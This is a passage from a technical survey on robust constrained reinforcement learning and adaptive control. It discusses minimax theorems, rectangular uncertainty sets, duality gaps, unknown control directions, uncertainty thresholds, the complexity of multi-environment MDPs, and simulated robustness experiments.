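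Grand-Clément shows that a memoryless policy has the same worst-case cost over an s-rectangular set whether or not the set includes the mixtures. An adaptive policy's worst-case cost can be higher when they are included. In the furnace example, a robot that switches corridors after a bad first trip has a worst-case cost of 0.87 over the two layouts. In their half-and-half mixture, both corridors have a hazard probability of 0.2 on every trip, so the robot has nothing to learn and every policy has a cost of 0.95.

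An sa-rectangular set doesn't need to be convex. The adversary can separately make each action as harmful as possible, so it gains nothing from seeing the policy first. If each locked corridor could be hot or cool independently of the other, the set would include a factory with two hot corridors, where every policy costs 9.

Convexity is not enough without rectangularity. Suppose the robot now has to drift the wrong way twice to reach the hot room, once as it leaves the crossing and once a step later. Otherwise it ends up in the cool room. A ventilation fan makes each wrong drift happen with probability λ on the left and 1 − λ on the right, where λ can be anything from 0 to 1. These environments form a convex set, but the same λ governs the transitions out of several states. A robot that turns left with probability p has an expected cost of

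8.1 × [pλ² + (1 − p)(1 − λ)²]

where 8.1 is the cost of entering the hot room at step 2 and staying there.

For any λ, the better corridor has a cost of at most 2.03, so each environment has a policy that meets a limit of 3. But a policy's cost is 8.1p at λ = 1 and 8.1(1 − p) at λ = 0. The larger is at least 4.05, so no single policy meets the limit in both environments. The engineer could make the set rectangular by letting λ vary separately at each point, but the larger set includes a factory where the first wrong drift has probability 1/2 on either side and the second is certain, so every policy has a cost of 4.05 there.

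Grand-Clément also proves a partial converse, that the state-by-state calculation is correct for all costs, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set, with its mixtures included, is s-rectangular. A problem with another kind of set may still have a common policy, but this can be hard to check. For general convex sets, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a given policy's worst-case cost reaches a given number. For an s-rectangular set, the adversary solves an ordinary Markov decision process in which it chooses transitions as its actions.

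Compactness matters least, because closing a set adds only limits of environments already in it. Costs vary continuously with the dynamics, so if every original environment has a policy that meets the cost limit, every added environment does too.

The theorem can also help explain why a robust problem has no solution. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, computed policies for repairing a machine with seven possible conditions. The aim was to minimize the machine's working cost while keeping a second cost, for lost or inferior production, below 170 for all transition probabilities in a convex, s-rectangular set. A parameter σ controlled how far most transition probabilities could move from their observed values. As σ rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the lowest working cost a policy could guarantee rose from 93 to about 160. At σ = 0.3, no policy could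 keep the second cost below 170 throughout the set.

Because there is only one limit, the minimax theorem implies that at σ = 0.3 the set contains an environment where every policy, adaptive or not, breaks that limit. The failure therefore did not arise because Varagapriya considered only memoryless policies, or because different environments needed different policies. When Varagapriya also capped the combined deviation at each state at 0.1, some policies met the limit again, with a guaranteed working cost of at most 137.

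### Two limits at once

With a second cost limit, conflicts can occur even in a convex, sa-rectangular set. Suppose a robot chooses once between two actions, a and b. Action b always leads to a hazard X. Action a leads to X with probability 0.4λ, to a different hazard Y with probability 0.4(1 − λ), and otherwise to safety, where λ can be anything from 0 to 1. The designer allows a probability of at most 0.5 for X and at most 0.25 for Y. (If each hazard costs 1 for a single step, multiplying these probabilities by γ turns them into expected discounted costs.)

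If the policy takes action a with probability q, the two probabilities are

P(X) = 1 − q + 0.4λq

P(Y) = 0.4(1 − λ)q

| λ | Limit on X requires | Limit on Y requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | q at least 0.5 | q at most 0.625 |
| 0.25 | q at least 0.556 | q at most 0.833 |
| 0.5 | q at least 0.625 | Nothing |
| 1 | q at least 0.833 | Nothing |

Every λ has a policy that meets both limits. But q must be at least 0.833 for λ = 1 and at most 0.625 for λ = 0, so no single policy meets the limits for both values of λ.

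A weighted average confirms this. The probability of X at λ = 1, weighted by 0.4, plus the probability of Y at λ = 0, weighted by 0.6, is 0.4(1 − 0.6q) + 0.6(0.4q), which equals 0.4 for every q. A policy that met both limits would have a weighted average of at most 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35. Memory can't help, because the robot makes only one choice.

Either limit alone would be easy to meet. Always taking a keeps the probability of X at or below 0.4 for every λ, and always taking b avoids Y completely. But the limit on X is hardest to meet at λ = 1 and the limit on Y at λ = 0, and the same policy must work in both cases. Unlike mixing A and B, mixing these two environments doesn't produce one in which every policy fails. At λ = 0.5, a robot that takes a 70 per cent of the time reaches X with probability 0.44 and Y with probability 0.14, well within both limits.

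A minimum reward that the policy must earn in every environment counts as a second limit, so a designer who requires such a minimum can't rely on the minimax theorem to rule out conflicts.

### How far the dynamics can move

Even with one limit and a rectangular set, the set may grow until it contains a hopeless environment. A simple example shows how soon this can happen. Suppose some policy is perfectly safe in the nominal environment, but any action may leak into a permanent hazard with probability up to δ per step. The hazard costs 1 per step, so at γ = 0.9 it costs 10 from the moment of entry. If V is the expected cost from a safe state when the leak is at its maximum, then

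V = γ[10δ + (1 − δ)V]

which gives

V = 9δ/(0.1 + 0.9δ)

No policy can do better than this in the leakiest environment, and the nominally safe policy matches it. With a limit of 3, that policy is feasible in every environment in the set if δ is at most 1/21 (about 4.8 per cent), and no policy is feasible in all of them if δ is larger.

The threshold for δ is much lower for longer runs. The limit of 3 is 30 per cent of the largest possible total cost, 10. At γ = 0.99, runs last 100 steps on average instead of 10, so the corresponding limit is 30, and the threshold is 1/231.

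For general dynamics, a standard bound on how much a policy's cost can rise between the nominal environment and a mismatched one is

γCδ/(1 − γ)²

where one-step costs lie between 0 and C. Here δ is the largest total-variation distance between the two environments' transition distributions for the same state and action. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event. An error of δ in one transition changes the expected remaining cost by at most δC/(1 − γ), and the discount weights of all the transitions add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying the two gives the bound.

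With C = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 90δ:

| δ | Cost of the leak | General bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 1/30 | 2.31 | 3 |
| 1/21 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 90 |

The two are close for small δ. For larger δ the general bound is too pessimistic, because it keeps counting new errors after the robot is already in the hazard. An engineer who relied on the bound would stop trusting the safe policy at δ = 1/30, although the policy stays within the limit up to δ = 1/21.

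A better argument shows that the leak is the worst mismatch possible at a given δ. Imagine running the same policy in both environments and matching the random draws as closely as possible. While the two runs are together, they stay together for another step with probability at least 1 − δ. After they separate, their costs differ by at most C per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives at most C times the cost of the leak. Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved a bound of this kind that is tight down to its constant factors and grows more slowly than δ. (The simulation lemma is the usual name for bounds on the error that an inaccurate model causes in a policy's estimated value.)

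A policy's slack in the nominal environment therefore guarantees some robustness. For example, a policy with a nominal cost of 2 and a limit of 3 stays within the limit in every environment up to δ = 1/81. This holds for any uncertainty set within that distance, whether or not it is convex or rectangular. If there are several limits, the designer can calculate a distance for each and use the smallest. At γ = 0.9, though, these distances are only a few per cent, while absolute robustness has to cover every environment up to δ = 1.

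### What learning algorithms assume about feasibility

Proofs that an algorithm will find a robust policy usually assume some version of Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraints with room to spare. It matters whether the same policy must do this in every environment or each environment can have its own.

In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens and Nitanda assume that, for some ζ above zero, every environment in the set has a policy that meets all the limits with a slack of at least ζ. This policy may differ between environments. They also assume that the set is convex and rectangular. If there is only one limit, the minimax theorem then implies that a single policy meets it with a slack of at least ζ in every environment.

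With two limits, the assumptions don't guarantee a common policy. The example with hazards X and Y satisfies both assumptions, since its set is convex and sa-rectangular, and for every λ some choice of q leaves a slack of at least 1/28, or about 0.036, in both probabilities. Yet no policy meets both limits for all λ, so the robust problem has no solution. Bossens and Nitanda defend their condition partly by arguing that the worst-case environment would typically have less slack anyway. This reasoning works best when there is one worst-case environment, but X and Y have different worst-case environments.

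Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, make the stronger assumption that some policy stays strictly within all the worst-case limits of the robust problem. This excludes the example with X and Y, but only by assuming that a common policy exists. Their theorem is about how to find the best such policy.

### Lagrangian duality

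The strong duality in the title of their paper is different from the minimax theorem. A common way to handle a constraint is to add it to the reward with a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that penalizes violations. For a requirement that some utility be at least ρ, the combined objective, or Lagrangian, is

worst-case reward + multiplier × (worst-case utility − ρ)

where the multiplier is at least zero. In the primal problem, the designer chooses the policy first and an opponent then chooses the multiplier that hurts most. In the dual problem, the opponent chooses first. Strong duality means that the two problems have the same value, and any difference between them is the duality gap. The minimax theorem compares the order of policy and environment, while Lagrangian duality compares the order of policy and multiplier.

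Without uncertainty about the dynamics, constrained decision processes have no duality gap under mild conditions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives a counterexample for the case with uncertainty. It has two states, s₀ and s₁, and starts in s₀. Action a₀ keeps the process in s₀. Action a₁ keeps it there with probability p and otherwise moves it to s₁, from which it always returns to s₀. Each step in s₀ earns a reward of 1, and each step in s₁ earns a utility of 1. The discount factor is 0.5, and p can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

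If p were known, reward and utility would add up to 2, because the process is always in one of the two states, so a designer could trade one for the other along a straight line. In the robust problem, the reward is lowest at p = 0.25, when a₁ leaves s₀ most often, and the utility is lowest at p = 0.75. The two worst cases come from different environments, and the line becomes a curve that bends downwards.

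The paper's numerical illustration sets ρ = 1, but the worst-case utility can't exceed 2/9, so no policy is feasible there. The example works with ρ = 1/9:

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always a₀ | 2 | 0 |
| Always a₁ | 1.455 | 0.222 |
| a₁ with probability 8/17 at each visit to s₀ | 1.7 | 0.111 |
| One coin toss, then always a₀ or always a₁ | 1.727 | 0.111 |

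The third policy is the best memoryless policy that meets the requirement, so the primal value is 1.7. The dual value is 19/11, or about 1.727, so the duality gap is 3/110.

The coin toss in the last row closes the gap. It is a mixed policy, which picks one deterministic policy at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout. Zhang and colleagues prove strong duality for mixed policies. The robot has to remember the result of the toss, so the policy is adaptive in the terms used here.

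Zhang and colleagues score a mixed policy by averaging the worst-case values of the policies it picks from. This makes the trade-off between reward and utility a straight line again, but it can be pessimistic because each policy is evaluated in its own worst environment. Scored this way, tossing a coin between left and right in A and B would have a loss of 9 instead of 4.5. However, their framework covers only sa-rectangular sets, and A and B don't form one.

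A common policy can exist even when there is a duality gap. The counterexample has a single requirement and a convex, sa-rectangular set, so the minimax theorem applies to its feasibility. At ρ = 1/9, every memoryless policy that takes a₁ with probability 8/17 or more meets the requirement for all values of p. The gap affects only the reward one might expect from a method based on multipliers. Conversely, the example with X and Y has no feasible policy and no duality gap. Its primal value is minus infinity, and its dual value also falls without limit if the multipliers for X and Y grow in the ratio 0.4 to 0.6.

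Policies are also harder to compute when reward and constraints have separate worst cases. Many algorithms for robust problems, and many for constrained ones, improve a policy by choosing the best action in each state according to the current estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove that this approach can't, in general, solve problems that are both robust and constrained. It works when the adversary controls a fixed share of each transition, as in the uncertainty set of Wang and Zou.

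*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* doesn't use multipliers. Its algorithm improves whichever constraint the current policy violates in the worst case, and improves the reward when no violation exceeds a set tolerance. The convergence theorem compares the result with the best feasible policy, so it too assumes that a feasible policy exists. It also allows the final policy to violate the constraints by an amount proportional to the largest distance between environments in the set, even with more training. So even when some policy satisfies the constraints in every environment, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find one.

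## Theorems on policies that learn the environment while acting

By the minimax theorem, adaptive policies have no advantage over memoryless ones when the set of environments is convex and rectangular. For other sets the advantage can be large, because a policy with memory can learn which environment it is in and act accordingly. Whether one policy can then work for all the environments depends on how much reward it loses while learning.

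### Mistakes that can be undone

In the locked-corridor example, the robot recognized its environment only when it was too late to act. Suppose the doors no longer lock. The left corridor still leads to the hazard in environment A, and the right corridor still leads to it in environment B, but the robot now spends only one step in the hazard or the cool room before returning to the crossing.

A memoryless policy that turns left with probability p has an expected cost of 4.74p in A and 4.74(1 − p) in B. The worst-case cost is lowest at p = 1/2, where it is 2.37. An adaptive policy can toss a coin for the first trip, see where it ends, and take the safe corridor from then on. It reaches the hazard at step 1 with probability 1/2 and never again, so its expected cost is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in both environments. No policy has a lower worst-case cost, because the first choice is always made without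 knowing the environment. With a cost limit of 1, the adaptive policy is feasible in both environments, but no memoryless policy is. The adaptive policy would also meet the limit without the coin toss, since one certain mistake costs only 0.9.

The adaptive policy's advantage shrinks as mistakes take longer to undo. If a wrong turn keeps the robot in the hazard for n steps before it can return, the policy's cost is 4.5(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

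| Steps in the hazard per wrong turn | Best memoryless policy | Best adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.37 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4.57 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 6.69 | 2.93 |
| No return | 7.56 | 4.5 |

At a limit of 1, the adaptive policy works if a mistake lasts at most two steps, and at a limit of 3, if it lasts at most ten. In general, a policy that relies on identifying its environment meets a limit of ε only if the loss from identifying it, plus the discounted loss from acting well afterwards, is at most ε. In this example, the loss from acting well afterwards is zero.

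Identification is slower when the evidence is noisy. In the furnace example, the corridors had hazard probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, so a single trip gives little evidence of which is which. Averaged over the two layouts, the first trip ends in the hot zone with probability 0.2 whatever the robot does. The probability is at least 0.18 for the second trip, however the robot uses the first result, and at least 0.1 for every later trip. The average discounted cost is therefore at least 0.62. No adaptive policy can meet a limit of 0.6 in both layouts, although a robot that knew its layout would have a cost of 0.47.

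### An unknown control direction

Control theorists have studied the same problem for longer, under other names. They call the policy a controller or feedback law and the environment a plant, and they usually ask for stability, which means that the state stays bounded or returns to a target. A simple case is

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + buₜ

where x is the distance from the target, u is the controller's input, and b is either +1 or −1. Without any input, the distance doubles at every step. The controller doesn't know b, so it doesn't know which way its input pushes.

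A fixed linear rule u = −kx multiplies the state by 2 − bk at each step. The state shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires k between 1 and 3 for b = +1 and between −3 and −1 for b = −1, so no single k works for both. An adaptive controller can apply any nonzero input once, compare x₁ with 2x₀ to find b, and then choose u₁ = −2bx₁, which brings the state to zero at the next step.

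Although one controller can stabilize both systems, there may be no controller that meets a given cost limit in both. Let the cost at each step be x², with x₀ = 1 and γ = 0.9. A controller that knows b reaches zero at step 1 and has a total cost of 1. If the controller doesn't know b, x₁² averages 4 + u₀² over the two signs, so the expected cost in one of the two systems is at least 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. With a limit of 3, each system therefore has a feasible controller, but no controller is feasible in both.

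*Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (Rantzer, 2020) bounds this loss for systems that also suffer disturbances. The main example is a double integrator, a system whose input sets its acceleration, such as a motorized cart on a frictionless track. The sign of the input's effect is unknown, as if the motor might be wired backwards, and no single linear feedback rule can stabilize the system for both signs. Rantzer's controller records how the state moves, checks which sign fits the record better, and applies the linear rule designed for that sign.

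The guarantee covers the learning phase. It bounds the total squared state and input minus a multiple of the total squared disturbance, so when there is no disturbance it bounds the total squared state and input. For a cart at rest one unit from its target, Rantzer's matrices give a bound of about 6.3 if the sign is known and 75 if it isn't. Part of this twelvefold gap may exist only because the proof is loose, since Rantzer expected the bound to be improved. The bound also grows with the square of the starting distance, so no finite limit covers every starting point.

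In Rantzer's example, an adversary who controls the disturbance does the most harm by making it grow exponentially. This keeps the current state large compared with past data and prevents the controller from identifying the sign with confidence. The subtracted term accounts for this, but limiting the cost without that term would require a separate limit on the disturbance. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (Kjellqvist and Rantzer, 2024) extends the approach to controllers that receive only a measured output. Its guarantee also holds under small departures from the assumed class of models.

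### Why eventual stability does not bound the cost

Rantzer's controller starts with a finite list of models. In the 1980s, Morse asked whether a controller could do without one. The system was dx/dt = ax + bu, with both a and the sign of b unknown, and Morse conjectured that no controller with a single internal variable could stabilize every system of this kind. Nussbaum refuted the conjecture in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983). A standard version of the solution, given in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025), is

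u = N(k)x, dk/dt = x²

with, for example, N(k) = k sin √k. The variable k rises as long as the state is away from zero. As it rises, N(k) swings between positive and negative values of growing size, so the controller tries both directions with more and more force until one of them works.

A short calculation shows why it must work. Multiplying the system's equation by x gives d(x²/2)/dt = (a + bN(k))x², and x² is dk/dt. If k starts at zero, integrating gives

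x²/2 = x₀²/2 + ak + b × (the integral of N from 0 to k)

The integral swings between positive and negative values that grow faster than k itself. If k rose forever, the right-hand side would eventually be negative for either sign of b, which is impossible because the left-hand side is a square. So k stops rising, and the state goes to zero.

The final value of k is also the total squared state over the whole run, so the same equation gives both. For a = 2 and x₀ = 1, the total is about 4.5 if b = −1, when the controller tries the correct sign first. If b = +1, it tries the wrong sign first, the state grows to 9.6 times its starting value before the controller reverses, and the total is about 17.8. A controller given the value of b could use u = −4bx, for a total of 0.25.

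The cost has no upper bound over the class. The size of N(k) is at most k, so the integral of N is at most k²/2. For b = ±1, the state therefore cannot reach zero before k reaches 2a, so the total cost is at least 2a. Nussbaum's rule stabilizes every system in the class, which requires only that the cost be finite in each one. Absolute robustness requires a single finite limit that holds for all of them, but the cost exceeds any limit ε in every system with a above ε/2.

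Large transients also appear in simulations of more complicated systems. *Extremum Seeking Nonovershooting Control of Strict-Feedback Systems Under Unknown Control Direction* (2026) tested a Nussbaum controller on a nonlinear system that had to follow a moving reference from below. The controller eventually followed the reference, but only after a wrong initial guess of the direction caused a very large overshoot. The paper's own controller probes the direction with fast oscillations and keeps the overshoot below a bound that the designer can make arbitrarily small. Some of the overshoot in Nussbaum's scheme therefore comes from its design rather than from ignorance of the sign. But this remedy depends on acting in continuous time, where a controller can correct a wrong push almost immediately. In the discrete example, the controller must wait a whole step to correct it, and no design brings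 the cost below 4.6.

### How much uncertainty any feedback law can handle

If the uncertainty is large enough, no controller achieves even stability. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, found the exact boundary for one class of systems:

yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁

Here w is a bounded disturbance and f is a completely unknown function. The number L measures the uncertainty and is roughly the steepest slope that f can have over long distances. The feedback laws can use the whole history in any way. If L is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.914, a single law keeps the output bounded for every f in the class. If L is at or above this value, for every law and every starting point, some f in the class makes the output unbounded.

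A controller that knows f can easily control any one of these systems by setting u = −f(y), which leaves only the disturbance. Above the boundary, policies therefore fail because different feasible environments require conflicting actions, and this applies to adaptive policies as well as memoryless ones.

The number comes from a race between exploration and error. Xie and Guo's controller estimates f(y) from the nearest output it has already seen, and it steers towards the middle of the range of past outputs. Leave out the disturbance, and let Rₙ be the width of that range after its nth expansion. The newest output lies Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁ beyond its nearest neighbour, so the estimate of f there can be wrong by L times that distance. The next output can miss the middle of the range by the same amount, which gives

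Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ/2 + L(Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁)

When L is below 3/2 + √2, the solutions of this recursion oscillate. The range of past outputs can't shrink, so it stops expanding when the recursion would turn downwards. If L is at or above this value, the recursion can grow forever.

| L | Largest width, if the first is 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 2.5 | 42 |
| 2.9 | About 900 billion |
| 3 | No limit |

At L = 2.9 the theorem guarantees stability, but the recursion allows the outputs to spread for about fifty steps first. No cost limit holds over the whole class for any L. Adding a constant to f does not change the measure of uncertainty, so f(y₀) can be any number, and the first output can be arbitrarily far from where the controller aimed it.

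More knowledge of f changes which systems feedback can stabilize. When the designer knows f except for a multiplier θ, as in yₜ₊₁ = θf(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁, whether feedback can stabilize the system depends on how fast f grows. Guo reports in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* that when f(y) grows like a power of y, the critical exponent is 4. Below that exponent, the controller can stabilize the system by estimating θ with least squares and cancelling the estimated drift, but at or above it every feedback law fails with positive probability. The failure comes from noise, which leaves a small error in even a good estimate of θ. The nonlinearity amplifies that error from step to step faster than new data can reduce it. Without noise, the controller could work out θ after one step and stabilize the system for any exponent.

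Liu (2026) showed in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* that the critical value falls from 4 to 3√3/2, about 2.6, when the exponent is unknown too. One observation can't separate the two unknowns, because a larger multiplier with a smaller exponent can produce the same drift at the observed distance and a very different drift farther out. The controller therefore has to observe the system at several distances while keeping it bounded.

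Liu's result also depends on whether the set of possible exponents is finite. If the exponent is known to be either 3 or 3.01, and the multiplier lies in a known bounded interval, some feedback law stabilizes every system, but no law does if the exponent can be anything from 3 to 3.01. Any finite selection of these systems therefore has a common stabilizing law, even though the whole collection does not. Compactness rules this out for decision processes with finitely many states and actions and a discounted cost, but not for systems with unbounded states and a stability requirement. An engineer who tested a fine grid of exponents would wrongly conclude that one law could stabilize the whole collection.

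Below the critical values, Liu's guarantee is closer to absolute robustness than Xie and Guo's. Liu's theorems give a single bound on the state for all parameters in the set, all starting points within a given distance, and all permitted disturbances, although the definition of stability lets the bound vary with each of these. A policy can therefore meet some finite cost limit throughout the set, though that limit may be very large.

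### Environments that keep changing

All these controllers rely on the environment staying the same. In *The uncertainty threshold principle*, Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977) introduced the principle of that name, which concerns systems whose parameters change at random at every step. They showed with a simple example that if the parameters vary too much, the infinite-horizon optimal control problem has no solution.

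In Ku, Athans and Varaiya's *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* (1977), the system is xₜ₊₁ = aₜxₜ + bₜuₜ plus noise. Nature draws a and b afresh at each step from distributions that the controller knows. The best linear rule multiplies the average squared state by

m = E[a²] − (E[ab])²/E[b²]

at each step, so it can stabilize the system only if m is below 1. When a = 2 and b is +1 or −1 with equal probability at every step, m is 4. The adaptive controller that managed the fixed unknown sign is useless here, because the sign it learns at one step says nothing about the sign at the next.

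Ku and colleagues proved that the discounted problem with discount factor γ has a solution whenever m is below 1/γ, a weaker condition than stability. Let a = 2 and let b have mean 1 and variance σ². The system can be stabilized if σ² is below 1/3, but at γ = 0.9 the discounted cost is finite for σ² up to 5/13 (about 0.385). Between these values, the best controller has a finite expected discounted cost even though the average squared state grows without limit. A controller can therefore meet a cost limit in an unstable system, whereas Nussbaum's rule stabilizes every system in its class without any common cost bound, so stability and a cost limit are independent requirements.

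Ranade and Sahai generalized the threshold in *Control Capacity* (2017) by defining the rate, in bits per step, at which a controller can remove uncertainty from a system when the effect of its input is random. Feedback can stabilize the system exactly when this rate exceeds the logarithm of the factor by which the uncontrolled state grows. Their definition gives the 1977 threshold for stability of the average squared state, as well as limits for weaker and stronger kinds of stability.

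Some environments change occasionally, which places them between a fixed environment and one redrawn at every step. Guo describes a system xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + uₜ + wₜ₊₁ in which A switches between two values with probability p per step, and the controller can't observe the switches. If the two values differ by D, feedback can stabilize the system exactly when D²p(1 − p) < 1. For D = 3, p must be below about 0.127 or above about 0.873. High values of p are allowed because an environment that changes at almost every step is nearly as predictable as one that hardly ever changes. At p = 1/2, past values of A don't help predict the next one, and the condition becomes D < 2, which agrees with the threshold principle.

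A controller designed for a fixed environment can also be slow to adapt when the environment changes. Rantzer simulated a reversal of the input's sign at step 10. The controller adapted, but more slowly than at the start, because the data from before the reversal still supported the old sign.

### Deciding whether a common policy exists

Raskin and Sankur designed multiple-environment decision processes to study algorithms that decide whether one policy is good enough in each of a finite list of fixed environments. They and later researchers mostly study the probability of reaching a goal or satisfying some other logical condition, rather than a discounted cost.

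The difficulty depends partly on how certain success must be. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two card games. In the first, someone removes one card from a deck of 52, and the player must name it after looking at the top card and reshuffling as many times as desired. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared will name the missing card correctly with probability 1. In the second game, someone adds a duplicate of one card, and the player must name that card. As in Bordais and Raskin's game with two types of card, longer sampling brings the probability of success as close to 1 as desired but never to 1.

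Drawing is free in both games. In the first, seeing all 51 cards takes about 230 draws on average. If each draw had a cost, a policy that wins with certainty could easily exceed a cost limit, and a player might have to guess earlier and accept some errors.

The known results use the class PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, though possibly in exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class.

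| Question | Fixed number of environments | Any number |
|---|---|---|
| Can one policy succeed with probability 1 in all? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Can policies come arbitrarily close to 1 in all? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Can one policy reach a given probability below 1 in all? | NP-hard for two | NP-hard |

*A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) settled the first question for a broad class of objectives, and Chatterjee and colleagues settled the second. For the third, which is the closest of these to a cost limit, Chatterjee and colleagues gave an algorithm that approximates the best guaranteed probability, but its memory use can grow doubly exponentially. Bordais and Raskin reduced this to polynomial memory when the transition probabilities are written in unary, a very lengthy notation, and to exponential memory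 otherwise.

A policy may also need unlimited memory. Raskin and Sankur gave an example with two environments in which the best policy must keep comparing how likely the history is under each environment. Finite memory is enough to succeed with probability close to 1, but their bound on the amount grows with 1/η², where η is the smallest nonzero difference between corresponding transition probabilities. Reducing η from 0.2 to 0.01 makes the bound about 400 times larger.

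Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved the result closest to the expected-cost question in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*. Their policy may see only part of the state and must earn a given expected total reward within a fixed number of steps in every environment on a list. Deciding whether such a policy exists is PSPACE-complete, which is no harder than the same problem with one known environment. The proof uses the fact that with n environments, a random choice among at most n deterministic policies is always enough. In the factory with unlocked doors, a coin toss between "try left first" and "try right first" is such a choice.

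Their result covers discounted costs approximately, because discounting makes costs in the distant future negligible. With one-step costs of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total cost. But with partial observation and an infinite horizon, no algorithm can compute the exact value in general, even for a single environment.

Researchers also search for good policies without requiring a complete decision procedure. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) describes an algorithm that repeatedly finds the environment where the current policy does worst and adjusts the policy to do better there. It handles sets of more than a hundred thousand models. In one example, where a robot must get around a rock in an unknown position, a policy with only two memory states is close to optimal.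 Because the algorithm computes the worst case over all the models, finding a policy whose worst case is within the limit proves that a common policy exists. If it finds none, one may still exist, since the search covers only policies with limited memory and may stop at a poor one.

Control theorists met a different obstacle when they looked for a single linear controller that stabilizes several linear systems. Such a controller may have internal memory, but it always processes the history in the same linear way. For two systems, checking a condition on the real axis is enough to decide whether such a controller exists. The pair xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ ± uₜ fails this condition. Stability requires the characteristic polynomial of the controlled system, scaled to have a positive leading coefficient, to be positive at every real number from 1 upwards. At 2, the polynomials for the two signs have opposite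 values, so they cannot both be positive. Blondel, Gevers and colleagues (1994) proved in *Simultaneous stabilization of three or more plants* that conditions of this type are not sufficient for three or more systems.

Blondel and Gevers (1993), in *Simultaneous Stabilizability of 3 Linear-systems Is Rationally Undecidable*, had already shown that no exact test built from the systems' coefficients by arithmetical operations can determine whether a single controller can stabilize three linear systems. This is weaker than undecidability in the usual sense, because it rules out one kind of formula, not every algorithm. It also applies only to linear controllers that don't change over time. Rantzer's adaptive controller is outside that class, and the theorem about it covers any finite number of linear systems for which a certain set of matrix inequalities has a solution.

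## Experiments with changed dynamics

A robustness experiment runs a trained policy in environments with different dynamics and compares its average cost in each with the limit. If the average is clearly above the limit in any of them, the policy is not absolutely robust. A single run above the limit does not show this, because the limit applies to expected cost and individual runs can exceed it.

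Passing every test shows that a policy is absolutely robust only if the tests are known to include the worst environment or a bound covers the untested environments. Testing only the extremes of a range can miss failures in between. Suppose the robot passes two junctions, and at each one a fan blows it left with probability λ and right with probability 1 − λ. If the way to the hot room is left at the first junction and right at the second, the robot ends up there with probability λ(1 − λ). This is zero at λ = 0 and at λ = 1, but 1/4 at λ = 1/2.

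One policy's failure also does not prove that every policy fails, since the learning algorithm may have missed a better one. The experiments below all took place in simulation, where researchers can change one property at a time and repeat a run as often as they like.

### Training with disturbed actions

Zubia and colleagues trained their agents in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. A small robot drives around and incurs costs when it runs into hazards, vases or walls. The easiest task has one hazard and a cost limit of 5. Of the other two, one has five hazards and a limit of 8, and the other has eight hazards, eight vases and a limit of 25. Each training epoch lasts 2,000 steps.

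The first agent, called the guide, learns in the nominal dynamics. In two variants, the robot carries out a blend of the guide's action, with weight 1 − α, and a disturbance, with weight α. The disturbance is either random noise or an action an adversary chooses to raise the cost. In a third variant there is no disturbance, but the guide gets a bonus for acting unpredictably.

Disturbed actions can stand in for changed dynamics because both alter where the robot ends up. This is easiest to see with a few discrete actions. If an opponent replaces the robot's action a with its own action b with probability α, the robot is in effect acting in an environment with the dynamics

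P_α(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α)P(s′ | s, a) + αP(s′ | s, b)

These dynamics are within a total-variation distance of α from the nominal ones, so training against the opponent covers a set of environments without anyone having to list them.

However, the set contains only dynamics that the robot's own actions could produce in the nominal environment. In the furnace example, an opponent can send the robot right when it tries to go left, which raises the hazard probability of turning left from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.2α. Always turning left meets the limit of 1 for α up to about 0.56, and it is never worse than turning right. This opponent cannot make the left corridor more dangerous than the right one, so training against it would not prepare the robot for a change in the furnace's location.

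After training, Zubia and colleagues varied the robot's mass and friction. Each took eight values from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal one, and they measured every guide's expected cost in all 64 combinations. For some of the guides trained with random noise, the highest of the 64 costs were:

| α | One hazard (limit 5) | Five hazards (limit 8) | Eight hazards, eight vases (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
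| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 96 | 859 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 272 | 834 |

The published results cover 15 guides for each of the three tasks, across all three kinds of training. Only 2 of these 45 guides met the limit in all 64 combinations, both in the task with one hazard. In the other two tasks, every guide exceeded the limit even on average over the combinations, although most had learned to be safe in the nominal dynamics.

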